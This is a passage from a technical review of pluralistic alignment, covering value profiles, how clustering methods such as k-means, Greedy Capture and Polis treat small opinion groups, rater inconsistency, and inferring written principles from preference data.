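Here X is the question, Y is the rating, and each H is the average loss of a decoder trained with or without R. The information is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The measure includes only the information that this decoder can use, so a better decoder might extract more from the same profile.

On OpinionQA, the decoder's average loss was 0.987 with no information about the rater, 0.829 with up to 32 of the rater's past answers, and 0.870 with a profile, a short list of values written from the same answers. The answers therefore contained 0.158 nats of usable information and the profile 0.117, or 74% as much. The profile preserved 71% of the usable information on DICES, 76% on Hatespeech-Kumar and 94% on ValuePrism.

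The profile provided a large share of the improvement that the examples did, but that improvement was modest. The examples raised the decoder's typical confidence in the true OpinionQA answer from about 37% to 44%, and the profile raised it to 42%. On the three large datasets with human raters, even the full set of examples removed only about 14% to 16% of the loss, so most of the uncertainty about people's answers remained.

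The results also depended on which model wrote the profiles. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the profiles used for the results above. When two smaller Google models wrote the profiles for DICES, the decoder predicted ratings slightly worse than it did with no profile.

Demographic labels did well on only one of the large datasets. On OpinionQA, all eleven labels together provided 0.128 nats, slightly more than the profile. Political ideology alone provided 0.091, while race provided 0.004, sex 0.002 and region nothing measurable. Whether ideology should count as a demographic label is debatable, since asking people whether they are conservative is already asking about their views. On Hatespeech-Kumar, 18 labels raised the decoder's accuracy from 70.5% to 70.7%. On DICES, five labels did not improve accuracy. Labels remain necessary for checking whether a system treats some groups worse than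 others, but on these two datasets they barely helped predict how a particular person would judge a comment or conversation.

The two small datasets gave no clear result. One of them, PRISM, is the closest to the task of training a chatbot. Giving the decoder a PRISM participant's earlier choices raised its accuracy from 56.6% to 58.0%, a gain smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. Sorensen and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shortage of data, as each participant had supplied only about six choices. The evidence for value profiles therefore comes from opinion surveys, moral judgments and content moderation, not from choices between chatbot responses.

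### Grouping raters by their profiles

Sorensen and colleagues then used the decoder to sort raters into groups, each of which shares a single profile. The procedure works as follows.

1. Draw 100 value profiles at random from those the encoder has written. These are the candidates.
2. For every question and every candidate, have the decoder predict the probability of each answer. This is the expensive step, because 1,000 questions require 100,000 predictions.
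3. For every rater and every candidate, add up the log losses on the ratings that the rater actually gave. A low total means that the candidate explains the rater well.
4. Choose the set of two, four or eight candidates that gives the lowest total loss when each rater uses whichever member of the set fits best. Since checking every possible set of eight would take too long, the algorithm starts from one set and replaces its members one at a time, keeping the best replacement, until nothing improves.
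5. Assign each rater to the best-fitting profile in the set. A new rater can join later by rating a few items.

In symbols, with L(r, v) for the loss of rater r under profile v, step 4 looks for the set C of the required size that minimises

$$\sum_{r} \min_{v \in C} L(r, v)$$

Suppose there are three raters and three candidates, with these losses:

| | Strict profile | Tolerant profile | Middling profile |
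|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 10 | 28 | 15 |
| Rater B | 12 | 25 | 14 |
| Rater C | 30 | 9 | 16 |

If only one profile is allowed, the middling one is chosen, with a total of 45, although it isn't the best fit for anybody. If two are allowed, the strict and tolerant profiles replace it, with a total of 31. Each group's reference preference is then a readable text that the encoder wrote for one rater, whereas the better-known k-means algorithm would represent the group by an average.

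The next table gives the usable information in each representation, as a percentage of the information in the raters' own examples.

| Dataset | All demographics | Own profile | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 2% | 71% | 60% | 88% | 93% |
| OpinionQA | 81% | 74% | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | 4% | 76% | −5% | 37% | 46% |
| ValuePrism | none collected | 94% | 0% | 20% | 23% |

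(For two groups on OpinionQA, the paper's main text gives 51% instead of 56%. Either way it is a majority.)

On DICES and OpinionQA, two shared profiles preserved most of the information, and eight did at least as well as giving each rater their own. A likely reason is that the encoder sometimes had only a couple of ratings from a person, and it is easier to tell from a few ratings which of eight types a person belongs to than to describe that person from scratch.

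On OpinionQA, one of the two groups consisted almost entirely of conservatives and the other mostly of liberals, even though neither model was given anyone's political affiliation. On DICES, the groups differed mainly in how readily people called a conversation toxic, and in the four-group version, age, gender, race, education and country were spread almost evenly across the groups. A researcher who recruited DICES raters by demographic quota could therefore end up with too many strict raters or too many tolerant ones without noticing.

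### When a few groups are enough

These results suggest that a small set of reference preferences can represent many people when they disagree mainly along one or two dimensions. American political opinion has a strong left-right division, and judgments of toxicity depend heavily on a person's general tolerance. Once the decoder can identify which side of such a division a rater is on, further details about the rater add little.

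Hatespeech-Kumar and ValuePrism didn't compress this way, and Sorensen and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the disagreements are really more complicated or the algorithm failed to find the right groups. A more specific explanation for ValuePrism is that its "raters" are thousands of separate values, rights and duties, each of which the researchers treated as a person. A hundred randomly drawn candidates would miss most of them, and nobody would expect eight to represent them all. ValuePrism usefully shows what happens when every member of a population holds a distinct view, but it isn't evidence that real people are like this. Hatespeech-Kumar is more worrying because its raters were real people, and eight groups still missed half of the usable information.

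Each dataset covered one kind of question, whereas a chatbot has to handle all kinds. If tolerance of offensive language were unrelated to political ideology, and each divided people in two, a model would need four groups to cover every combination. With ten unrelated two-way divisions, it would need 2^10, or 1,024. Real opinions are correlated, so the true number is smaller, but the number of groups that suffices for toxicity ratings is a poor guide to how many a general-purpose model would need. A model could instead use a separate small set of groups for each subject, but it would then have to determine which subject each request belongs to.

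The percentages can also be high when groups are missing. DICES has 160 raters, and the clustering used about 80 of them. At most one of those 80 would have held a view shared by 1% of people. The score is an average over raters, so getting that person entirely wrong would hardly have changed it.

### Whether a rating measures a value

All of this assumes that a rating reveals something lasting about the person who gave it. Researchers have had reason to doubt this since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people surveyed more than once often gave only weakly related answers to the same political questions. Many seemed to have had no opinion and to have picked an answer because they were asked. Converse called such answers non-attitudes.

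Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that feedback for training language models has the same problem. They distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and from measurement artifacts, such as a score from a rater who misread the task. Only the remaining responses express a settled view. In most work on pluralistic alignment, researchers assume that all responses express settled views and study how to combine them.

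Their main test was to find cases where the same person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, they found 683 such pairs, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of them. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the scores differed by that much in 36% of 673 pairs. They matched the pairs by embedding similarity, so some of the prompts may have differed in ways that mattered to the rater.

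Their stricter tests avoid that objection. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. For PluriHarms, they picked three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. About 71% of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One participant scored two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

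The 44 cases are a small sample chosen because they were inconsistent, so they don't show that most PRISM ratings are meaningless. The researchers also relied on their own judgment to classify them. The differing "Hello" scores may be reasonable, because PRISM participants usually rated several responses side by side. The same greeting could have been the best of four on one occasion and the worst on another.

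Random inconsistency would mostly blur the clusters, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency in PluriHarms was systematic. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that unstable judgments bias the data towards permissiveness. However, part of the pattern could come from the scale itself, because someone who scores every prompt between 95 and 100 has less room to vary than someone who uses the whole range.

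A filter meant to remove noise could also remove tolerant people, which matters to anyone who wants to preserve minority views. Demographic checks wouldn't reveal the loss, since neither demographics nor ideology predicted who was inconsistent. Nobody has yet shown that filtering produces a better reward model.

The usable-information measure offers some protection against noise, because if a person's ratings were random, a profile based on half of them wouldn't help to predict the other half. Some of the loss that no representation could remove may therefore come from people rating inconsistently. But held-out prediction can't detect a rater who consistently interprets a question differently from other raters. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent, and a clustering algorithm will record a difference in values when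 they may only differ on what the word means. The strict and tolerant groups in DICES could partly reflect different ideas of what "toxic" means. Interviewing a few members of each group might settle this, but repeating the questions wouldn't.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raise the possibility that ratings depend on the conditions in which people work. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide all day, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no data on whether this happens. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, and it isn't known how many preference raters work in similar conditions. What they do show is that a shared shift of this kind would survive averaging. If a fraction f of ratings come from people in the altered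 state, and the state raises their probability of preferring a response by δ, the overall probability changes from p₀ to

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

The formula doesn't include the number of raters, so hiring more people in the same conditions wouldn't help. If, for illustration, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%. Training can then enlarge the difference. With β = 0.1 in the penalty described earlier for departing from the starting model, a model that would have given the two responses equally often gives the favoured one about 77% of the time.

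Clustering could make such an effect harder to recognise. If one contractor's staff were all under strain and another's were not, the algorithm might put the two workforces in separate clusters, and the developer would mistake a difference in working conditions for a difference in values. To check for this, the developer would need to record who employed each rater, when each rating was made and what the rater had been reading beforehand. Public datasets rarely include that information.

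## Grouping the viewpoints and what happens to small groups

A clustering algorithm groups people by their positions in the chosen representation and usually gives each group a centre, which the developer can turn into a reference preference. People far from every centre have no reference preference close to their view.

### K-means

K-means is among the oldest and most common clustering algorithms. The researcher sets the number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for the k centres that minimise the total squared distance from each person to the nearest centre:

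$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{j} \|x_i - c_j\|^2$$

Here x_i is the position of person i, and c_j is the position of centre j. The usual procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, has four steps.

1. Pick k people at random and use their positions as the first centres.
2. Assign everyone to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nobody changes group.

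Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase the total, so the algorithm always stops. But it may stop at a grouping that small changes can't improve, even when a very different grouping would be better, so researchers run it from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest total. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) did this with ratings from members of citizens' assemblies, using five groups and 30 starts for each topic. It then described each group by the five considerations on which the group's average rating differed most from the topic's average.

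### The cost of merging two groups

If a population has more camps than k-means has centres, some camps must share. Take one group of a people and another of b people, with their average positions a distance d apart. Their shared centre lies bd/(a+b) from the first average and ad/(a+b) from the second, so merging them raises the total by

$$a\left(\frac{bd}{a+b}\right)^2 + b\left(\frac{ad}{a+b}\right)^2 = \frac{ab}{a+b}\,d^2$$

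Disagreement within each group doesn't affect this cost, because it contributes the same amount before and after the merger. When a is much smaller than b, ab/(a+b) is close to a, so the cost is roughly the small group's size times the squared distance.

A survey might score how far people want to restrict cars in a city centre, with 45 people at 0, 45 at 4 and 10 at 7. A researcher wants to divide them into two groups using k-means, which minimises the total squared distance between people and their group's centre. Merging the 10 people at 7 with the 45 at 4 gives a total of (45 × 10/55) × 3², or 73.6. Merging the two large groups gives (45 × 45/90) × 4², or 360. K-means therefore puts the 10 with the 45 at 4, and their shared centre is 4.55, a position nobody holds. That centre is only 0.55 from the 45 people at 4 but 2.45 from the 10 at 7.

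The 10 people would get their own centre only if they were more than 6.6 from the group at 4, because (450/55) × d² exceeds 360 only when the distance d is greater than that. A group of 45 would need to be just over 4 away, and a single person more than 19.

Interviewing more people doesn't help a small group keep its own cluster if the proportions stay the same. Going from 45, 45 and 10 people to 4,500, 4,500 and 1,000 multiplies the squared error of each possible grouping by a hundred, so k-means produces the same clusters. Oversampling the small group does increase the error from merging it, but only if the researcher clusters the data before weighting the group back down to its true share.

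Some random starts do give the 10 their own centre. If the two starting people are at 4 and 7, the algorithm assigns everyone at 0 to the centre at 4, which then moves to 2. The people at 4 are now 2 away from that centre and 3 away from the one at 7, so nobody changes group and the algorithm stops. This happens for about 9% of randomly chosen pairs. But this grouping's total is 360, so a researcher who keeps the grouping with the lowest total will discard it.

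### When outliers and loose groups take the centres

A third centre would solve the problem in this example, but k-means doesn't always give an extra centre to the group that most people would expect. Suppose 48 people are at 0, 48 at 1, 2 at 100 and 2 at 120, and k is 3. Merging the two large groups adds (48 × 48/96) × 1², or 24, to the total squared distance that k-means minimises. Merging the two pairs adds (2 × 2/4) × 20², or 400. K-means therefore merges the large groups, so 96 people share one centre at 0.5 and the other four people get two centres.

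Whether this is a mistake depends on what the distances mean. If they accurately measure how much people's wishes differ, each of the 96 is only 0.5 from their shared centre, while a shared centre for the four outliers would leave each of them 10 away. But embeddings can place opposite stances close together, so 0 and 1 could be the two sides of the city's main political dispute. K-means also gives the four outliers centres whether they belong to a small religious community or clicked at random.

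Squaring the distances contributes to this result. K-medians, a related method, adds up the unsquared distances instead. Merging the groups at 0 and 1 then gives a total of 48, and merging the two pairs gives a total of 40, so the large groups each get a centre. In the earlier example, however, k-medians still merges the 10 people at 7 with the 45 at 4, and it puts the shared centre at 4, so the 10 no longer influence its position.

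Clustering can also give extra centres to a group with loosely related views and leave groups that agree closely to share one. Chen, Fain and colleagues (2019), in *Proportionally Fair Clustering*, compare this to a city that builds two parks for a sprawling suburb and one for two dense neighbourhoods to share. Suppose 100 people are spread evenly over a width of 10, and two compact groups of 100 people each are 3 apart and far from the loose group. Splitting the loose group into two halves lowers the k-means total by *aw*²/16, where *a* is the number of people and *w* is the width, which here is 625. Separating the two compact groups lowers it by only 450, so with three centres, the loose group gets two and the compact groups share one, although all three groups are the same size.

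The same arithmetic helps explain the "uniform effect", the tendency of k-means to produce clusters of similar size. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a paper on speech recognition, describes how the centre of a minority cluster gradually moves into the majority's region. According to *Clustering* (2018), k-means may split a dense cloud of points and group some of them with distant points, because putting too many points in one cluster increases the total error it tries to minimise.

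Giving small clusters more weight counteracts the effect, but it also increases the influence of outliers (*Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, 2024). Another remedy is to use more clusters than seem necessary, then merge similar ones. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) illustrates this with three groups of unequal size. K-means with three clusters didn't separate them correctly. With six, it isolated the smaller groups and split the largest into four, which a second step could then join.

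Splitting viewpoints into too many clusters works fairly well for reference preferences, because a reader can spot two near-identical principles on a list more easily than a missing one. The rule for merging clusters still needs care, since a rule based on the k-means total would merge the small groups first.

### Proportional fairness and Greedy Capture

Chen and colleagues proposed judging a clustering by whether any sufficiently large group has a justified complaint. If there are n people and k centres, any n/k people (rounded up) are entitled to a centre. They have a complaint if some other available centre would be closer to every one of them than their current nearest centre. In symbols, let D_i(X) be the distance from person i to the nearest centre in the chosen set X. A group S of at least n/k people blocks X if there is an available centre y such that

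$$d(i,y) < D_i(X) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

The clustering is proportionally fair if no group blocks it. In the example with outliers, n/k rounds up to 34. All 48 people at 0 would be closer to a centre at 0 than to the one at 0.5, so the k-means solution is unfair by this definition. The definition covers every group that is large enough, so nobody has to decide beforehand which groups deserve protection. This is useful when demographic labels predict people's views poorly.

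Chen and colleagues introduced an algorithm called Greedy Capture to find a fair or nearly fair clustering. *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* (2026) calls it the "go-to" method for this purpose. It works as follows.

1. Draw a ball of radius zero around every available centre, and let all the balls grow at the same speed.
2. When a ball contains at least n/k people whom no centre has captured yet, open its centre and assign those people to it.
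3. Let the balls around open centres keep growing, and assign any remaining people they reach to those centres.
4. Stop when everyone has a centre.

In the example with outliers, suppose the available centres are the four positions that people hold. At radius zero, the balls around 0 and 1 each contain 48 people, so both centres open immediately. The four people who remain are fewer than the 34 needed to open another centre. The ball around 1 captures the pair at 100 when the radius reaches 99, and the pair at 120 when it reaches 119. The four outliers get no centre of their own, and the third centre goes unused.

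Greedy Capture guarantees only approximate fairness. For any group of at least n/k people and any alternative centre, switching to that centre would shorten at least one member's distance by a factor of at most 1 + √2 (about 2.41).

To prove this, suppose every member of such a group would prefer centre y, and let r be the distance from y to the farthest member. Once the ball around y reached radius r, it contained the whole group, so the algorithm would have opened y unless some open centre x had already captured a member, i, within that radius. Then i is at most r from x. By the triangle inequality (going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly), the farthest member is at most 2r + d(i,y) from x. Write z for r/d(i,y). Switching to y would shorten i's distance by a factor of at most z, and the farthest member's by at most 2 + 1/z. The first limit rises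 with z and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at z = 2 + 1/z, which gives z = 1 + √2.

No algorithm can guarantee perfect fairness for every set of distances, because preferences can form a cycle. Chen and colleagues show this with three people and three available centres at the following distances.

| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 | Centre 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
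| Person A | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Person B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Person C | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If only centre 1 is open, A and B would each halve their distance by switching to centre 3. If only centre 3 is open, A and C would each halve theirs by switching to centre 2. If only centre 2 is open, B and C would each halve theirs by switching to centre 1.

If two copies of this trio are far apart and there are three centres in total, one trio gets at most one centre. With six people and three centres, two people are enough to block (6/3 = 2). Some pair in that trio can therefore always halve its distances, whichever centres are open.

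This example shows that no method can guarantee a factor below 2. That limit stood for seven years, until Cookson, Deltl and Oh (2026), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Proportionally Fair Clustering*, used a computer search to raise it to 2.1508. The best possible guarantee for arbitrary distances therefore lies between 2.1508 and 2.41. For ordinary straight-line distances, Greedy Capture guarantees a factor of 2, and *Proportional Clustering, the β-Plurality Problem, and Metric Distortion* (2025) gives the corresponding limit as 2/√3, or about 1.15. When everyone's position lies on a single line, a perfectly fair clustering always exists.

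### Groups too small to be owed a centre

This definition guarantees nothing to a group smaller than n/k, however far the group is from every centre. With 1,000 people and eight centres, a group needs 125 members to qualify. To protect a view held by 1% of people, a developer would need 100 centres, which is too many for a short list. Chen and colleagues count this size threshold as an advantage because it makes the result robust to outliers, but the algorithm cannot distinguish a small minority from a few unreliable answers.

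The threshold can exclude large groups too. In the car example with two centres, a group needs 50 people to be entitled to a centre, so neither group of 45 qualifies. When the radius reaches 3, the balls around 4 and 7 both contain 55 people, and Greedy Capture can open either. If it opens 7, the 45 people at 0 are too few to open another centre, so they eventually join that one. Ninety of the 100 people would prefer a centre at 4. This outcome still satisfies the guarantee, because the people at 0 would shorten their distance from 7 to 4, a factor of only 1.75.

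A different threshold, the Droop quota from the theory of elections, avoids this result. It entitles any group larger than n/(k+1) to a centre, which means at least 34 people here. Greedy Capture then opens centres at 0 and 4 immediately. The algorithm still can't open more than k centres, because k+1 groups of that size would contain more people than the population. The 10 people at 7 remain unprotected.

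A developer can also place any unused centres. Adding a centre never increases anyone's distance to the nearest one, so it can't create a new complaint. In the example with outliers, placing the spare third centre at 100 or 120 would help the four people there without making the other 96 worse off, though the definition doesn't require it.

The guarantee also depends on which centres are available. In the value-profile clustering described earlier, the algorithm chose from 100 randomly drawn profiles. If none of those profiles suits a group, its members can't point to a better one, so they count as fairly served under the definition.

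Chen and colleagues used three datasets to test how much fairness conflicts with minimising the k-means total. On measurements of 150 iris flowers, k-means found perfectly fair solutions. On the records of 768 diabetes patients, it did not always do so, but a second algorithm, which repeatedly swaps in centres that large groups would prefer, came within 1% of perfect fairness. On a large set of network-traffic records, k-means was 1,000 to 10,000 times worse on fairness, and the fair solution was worse by a similar factor on the k-means total, probably because of extreme outliers. However, with up to 10 centres, adding at most three more was enough to nearly match the better result on each measure. None of these datasets contains opinions, so the results don't show how severe the conflict would be for a population's viewpoints.

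All of this assumes that people care only about their distance to a centre. If a developer trains a reward model on a group's pooled ratings, members also have reason to care about who else is in the group. A version of Greedy Capture exists for that case, but *Unifying Proportional Fairness in Centroid and Non-Centroid Clustering* gives an example in which no clustering comes within any fixed factor of fairness on both distance to the centre and who else is in the group.

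### Choosing the number of groups

The k-means total can't help a researcher to choose k, because it keeps falling as k rises and reaches zero when everyone has their own centre. The usual alternative is the silhouette score. For person i, let a_i be the average distance to the other members of their cluster, and b_i the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The person's score is

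$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

A score near 1 means the person is much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, and a negative score means the other cluster is closer. The researcher averages the scores for each value of k and picks the k with the highest average.

The average score is a poor guide to how the clusters are divided among people. In the example with outliers, the k-means grouping, which gives two of the three clusters to four people, scores 0.995. Separating the people at 0 from those at 1 and putting the four outliers together gives the same score. The scores of a group that makes up 1% of the population can change the average by at most 0.02. *Metric geometry for ranking-based voting* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated elections with three groups of very unequal size, where two clusters and three appeared equally suitable.

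A high silhouette score doesn't prove that there are any groups. If people are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half produces an average score of about 0.63. The score is also undefined for a single cluster, so a researcher who relies on it will always find at least two groups, even in a population that largely agrees.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, use a version that corrects for chance. The raw score depends partly on how widely the distances vary, so scores from two representations of the same items aren't comparable. To correct for this, they draw 2,000 random groupings with the same cluster sizes as the real one and calculate the silhouette of each. If S is the real score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the random ones, the adjusted score is

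$$S^* = \frac{S - \mu}{\sigma}$$

An adjusted score of 2 means that the grouping is two standard deviations better than random groupings of the same shape. Adjusted scores can be compared across representations and numbers of clusters. But the adjustment doesn't solve the problem of the evenly spread line, because cutting the line in the middle is also far better than sorting people at random.

Liu and colleagues clustered values rather than people. They trained four open models on one value at a time from Anthropic's constitution and measured how this changed the models' adherence to 66 values. They then tested which representations of the values predicted these changes. The similarity between embeddings of the values' written descriptions correlated only 0.05 with the measured changes. The best representations, which used the models' internal activity as they processed responses for and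 against each value, reached a correlation of 0.45.

One study grouped 266 values found in conversations with Claude using k-medoids, which resembles k-means but requires each cluster's centre to be one of the items. With k set to 4, the clusters concerned healthy relationships, rigorous work, the welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. When checked against the measured training effects, the study's grouping had an adjusted silhouette of 2.61, compared with 0.95 for an existing grouping based on text embeddings.

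Written principles with similar embeddings may still change a model in different ways, so a principle that seems redundant after clustering may not be. Liu and colleagues also trained a model on 64 sets of six values. When the values in a set had more similar internal representations, the model tended to follow them more reliably even when the researchers inserted text that contradicted them (a correlation of 0.43). Reference preferences chosen to cover opposing viewpoints would probably have less similar representations, so they might be harder to train in reliably. But the researchers tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and used random combinations of values, so the effect on a deliberately diverse set is unknown.

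Researchers can also avoid choosing k, the number of clusters. In hierarchical clustering, every item starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until no pair is more similar than a threshold. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Beyond Preferences* for some of the principles in their Grounded Constitutional AI. They argue that too large a k leaves duplicates, while too small a k groups unrelated principles together.

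A threshold doesn't take group size into account, so one person with an unusual view gets the same standing as half the population. If clusters merge when their averages are less than 2 apart, the car example keeps all three groups, including the 10 people at 7. The example with outliers gives the same result as k-means, with 0 and 1 merged and separate clusters at 100 and 120. A threshold of 0.5 would keep all four of its groups. Instead of choosing the number of groups, the researcher chooses how different two views must be to count as distinct, which is easier to explain but matters just as much.

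The clusters also depend on how similarity between them is defined. Single linkage compares the closest members of two clusters, so it can join people with very different views through a chain of people with intermediate views. Complete linkage compares the farthest members, which keeps each cluster compact but can separate people with similar views.

Bell and colleagues use proportionally fair clustering to group principles that people wrote themselves. They set the maximum number of clusters so that each represents at least three data points, which means a group of three can have a claim to a cluster. With this limit, 1,000 statements could produce 333 clusters, so most of the shortening happens in later steps.

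### How Polis groups people by their votes

Polis, the consultation tool, has to cluster people who have each voted on only some of the statements. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the original method in *Polis*.

1. Take the table of votes, with each pass recorded as 0. Fill each blank with the average vote on that statement, and remove anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.
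2. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes vary most, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map.
3. Move people who cast few votes away from the middle of the map. The algorithm multiplies each person's position by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number that the person voted on.
4. Run k-means with 100 clusters, mainly to speed up the display. Then run it again on those clusters for each k from 2 to 5, and choose the k with the best silhouette score. The displayed number of groups changes only when a new k has come out best four times in a row.

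Step 3 is a rough correction. It multiplies a person's distance from the middle by about four if they have voted on 30 of 500 statements, and by more than eight if they have voted on seven, so a few votes can make someone look extreme. Small and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may be too strong early in a conversation.

Small groups can disappear in step 2, before the clustering begins. If a share p of the participants differs from everyone else by a distance d in some direction, the variance in that direction is p(1−p)d². Merging the group with everyone else would raise the k-means total of squared distances by this variance times the number of people. To produce as much variance as a disagreement between two equal halves of the population, a group of 2% would have to be about 3.6 times as far from everyone else as the halves are from each other. If two disagreements that produce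 more variance take up both dimensions of the map, the small group's distinctive views don't appear on it. The limit of five groups excludes other small groups.

The order in which Polis shows statements has a similar effect. The chance that Polis shows a statement depends on the square of several factors, including the share of voters who agree with it. If 60% agree with one statement and 6% with another, the first is 100 times as likely to come up next, other things being equal. New statements get a temporary boost of up to 81 times that falls to 9 times after ten votes. A statement that appeals only to a small group therefore tends to collect few votes after its first appearances, which leaves the algorithm little evidence that the group exists.

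Polis also recalculates the map as votes arrive. According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, each update starts from the previous axes, centres and number of groups, so the final grouping can depend on the order of the votes. *Opinion Groups*, a guide from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes k-means as "very limited" in the patterns it can find but predictable and easy to interpret. The guide adds that there is no single right way to detect opinion groups.

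Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, adapted the method to identify viewpoints for a test of language models. Their version measures the distance between two people using only the statements both voted on, and never fills in missing votes. It scales positions for participation as Polis does. It starts with a maximum of 10 or 20 clusters, creates a new one when a person is too far from every centre, and merges clusters that are very similar. For each question, they tried 54 combinations of settings, with five random starts for each combination, and kept the result with the highest silhouette score. The settings included a minimum cluster size of one, three or five people.

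This version can find much smaller groups. About 60 people answered each question, and on 15 political questions the algorithm found between 3 and 19 clusters per question. Nineteen clusters would average about three people each, and some clusters contained only one person. The mean silhouette score was 0.38, which the researchers interpret as moderate separation with some overlap.

As a further check, they looked at how people voted on each other's statements. On average, participants approved of 85% of the statements by other members of their cluster and disapproved of 6%. For statements by outsiders, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. These figures suggest that the clusters capture real disagreements, but the algorithm formed the clusters from the same votes, so some difference was bound to appear. Votes not used in the clustering would provide a stronger test.

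Distances based only on shared votes can also break the triangle inequality. The proof for Greedy Capture relies on that inequality, so its guarantee doesn't apply to these distances. For example, if Ana and Ben agree on every statement they both voted on, and so do Ben and Chloe, both distances are zero. But Ana and Chloe may have both voted on statements that Ben didn't, and disagreed on all of them. One minus the cosine similarity, a common distance for embeddings, can break the inequality too, but the straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to the same length does not. The original Polis method avoids the problem by filling in the missing votes and measuring distances on the map, but those distances depend partly on votes that nobody cast.

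## From clusters to written principles

Constitutional training requires written principles, so a person or program must write a principle to represent each cluster and decide which principles to include in the final list. Researchers have started from people's choices between responses, the reasons people give for those choices, and statements that people write and vote on. Some cluster the people, while others cluster candidate principles without recording who holds them, which makes it harder to tell whose views the final list leaves out.

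### Inferring principles from choices

In ordinary constitutional training, a model uses a list of principles to choose between responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reverse this. They begin with choices that people have already made and look for the short list of principles that would best lead a model to make the same ones:

$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |c| \le n$$

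Here p_o is the set of people's choices, p_M(c) is the set of choices model M makes when it follows constitution c, agreement is the share of choices that match, and n is the maximum number of principles. Nobody can check every possible constitution, so the algorithm looks for a good one in five steps.

1. Show a language model each pair of responses and the one that the person preferred, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
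2. Turn the candidate principles into embeddings and group them with k-means.
3. Keep one principle from each cluster, picked at random.
4. Have a model apply each remaining principle to every pair. It picks a response or marks the principle as irrelevant.
5. Discard principles that don't help to reproduce the choices and those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. Rank the rest by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones, and keep the top n.

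The clustering only removes duplicates, and it matters less than the testing. When Findeis and colleagues did not remove duplicates, results improved on two of their four test sets and got worse on the other two. When they skipped the testing and filtering, results got worse on all four.

The main test used 648 comparisons from AlpacaEval, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. GPT-4o matched the majority's choices about equally well with and without a constitution, because its own preferences were already similar. When every choice was reversed, a constitution drawn from 65 comparisons raised GPT-4o's agreement on 65 new ones from 27% to 66%. This is encouraging for minority viewpoints because it means a few sentences can convey preferences that a model doesn't share. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same constitutions, so the result depends on which model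 follows them.

However, the method can't find a minority's principles in pooled data. Suppose 70 people prefer detailed answers, 30 prefer concise ones, and each judges the same ten pairs. "Choose the more concise response" predicts 300 choices correctly and 700 incorrectly, so step 5 discards it. A developer who wants to keep this principle has to separate the two groups before looking for principles.

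Principles that apply to few situations are also at a disadvantage. In a set of 1,000 comparisons, a principle about religious questions might be relevant to 100 and correct on 90 of them, for a net score of 80. A vague principle that is relevant to 900 and correct on 495 scores 90, although it is right only 55% of the time. If the religious principle were relevant to only 99 comparisons, the 10% rule would remove it regardless of its accuracy.

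Findeis and colleagues wrote separate constitutions for two regional groups from PRISM whose rankings of particular models differed from the average. The first group's choices suggested a preference for concise answers, and the second group's often suggested a preference for more detail. Each constitution predicted its own group's choices better than the other group's. But the first group's data consisted of 30 comparisons, all of which Mistral 7B had won, so the principle favoring concise answers may describe how Mistral 7B differs from other models as much as it describes the people who chose its answers. With so few comparisons, the researchers also had to test each constitution on the same choices they had used to write it.

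### Why one choice fits many principles

Bell and colleagues use an example from HelpSteer2, an open dataset of rated responses, to illustrate a deeper problem. A user wrote, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologised for not speaking "whatever language that is" and asked the user to rephrase in English. The annotator preferred the other, longer response, which named the two words it didn't understand and asked for more context.

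The annotator wrote that they chose the longer reply because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, while the longer one was more open to the possibility that the user was being playful. A model asked to explain this choice might reasonably propose "choose the more detailed response" instead. A constitution based on that principle would reward long replies, even rude ones.

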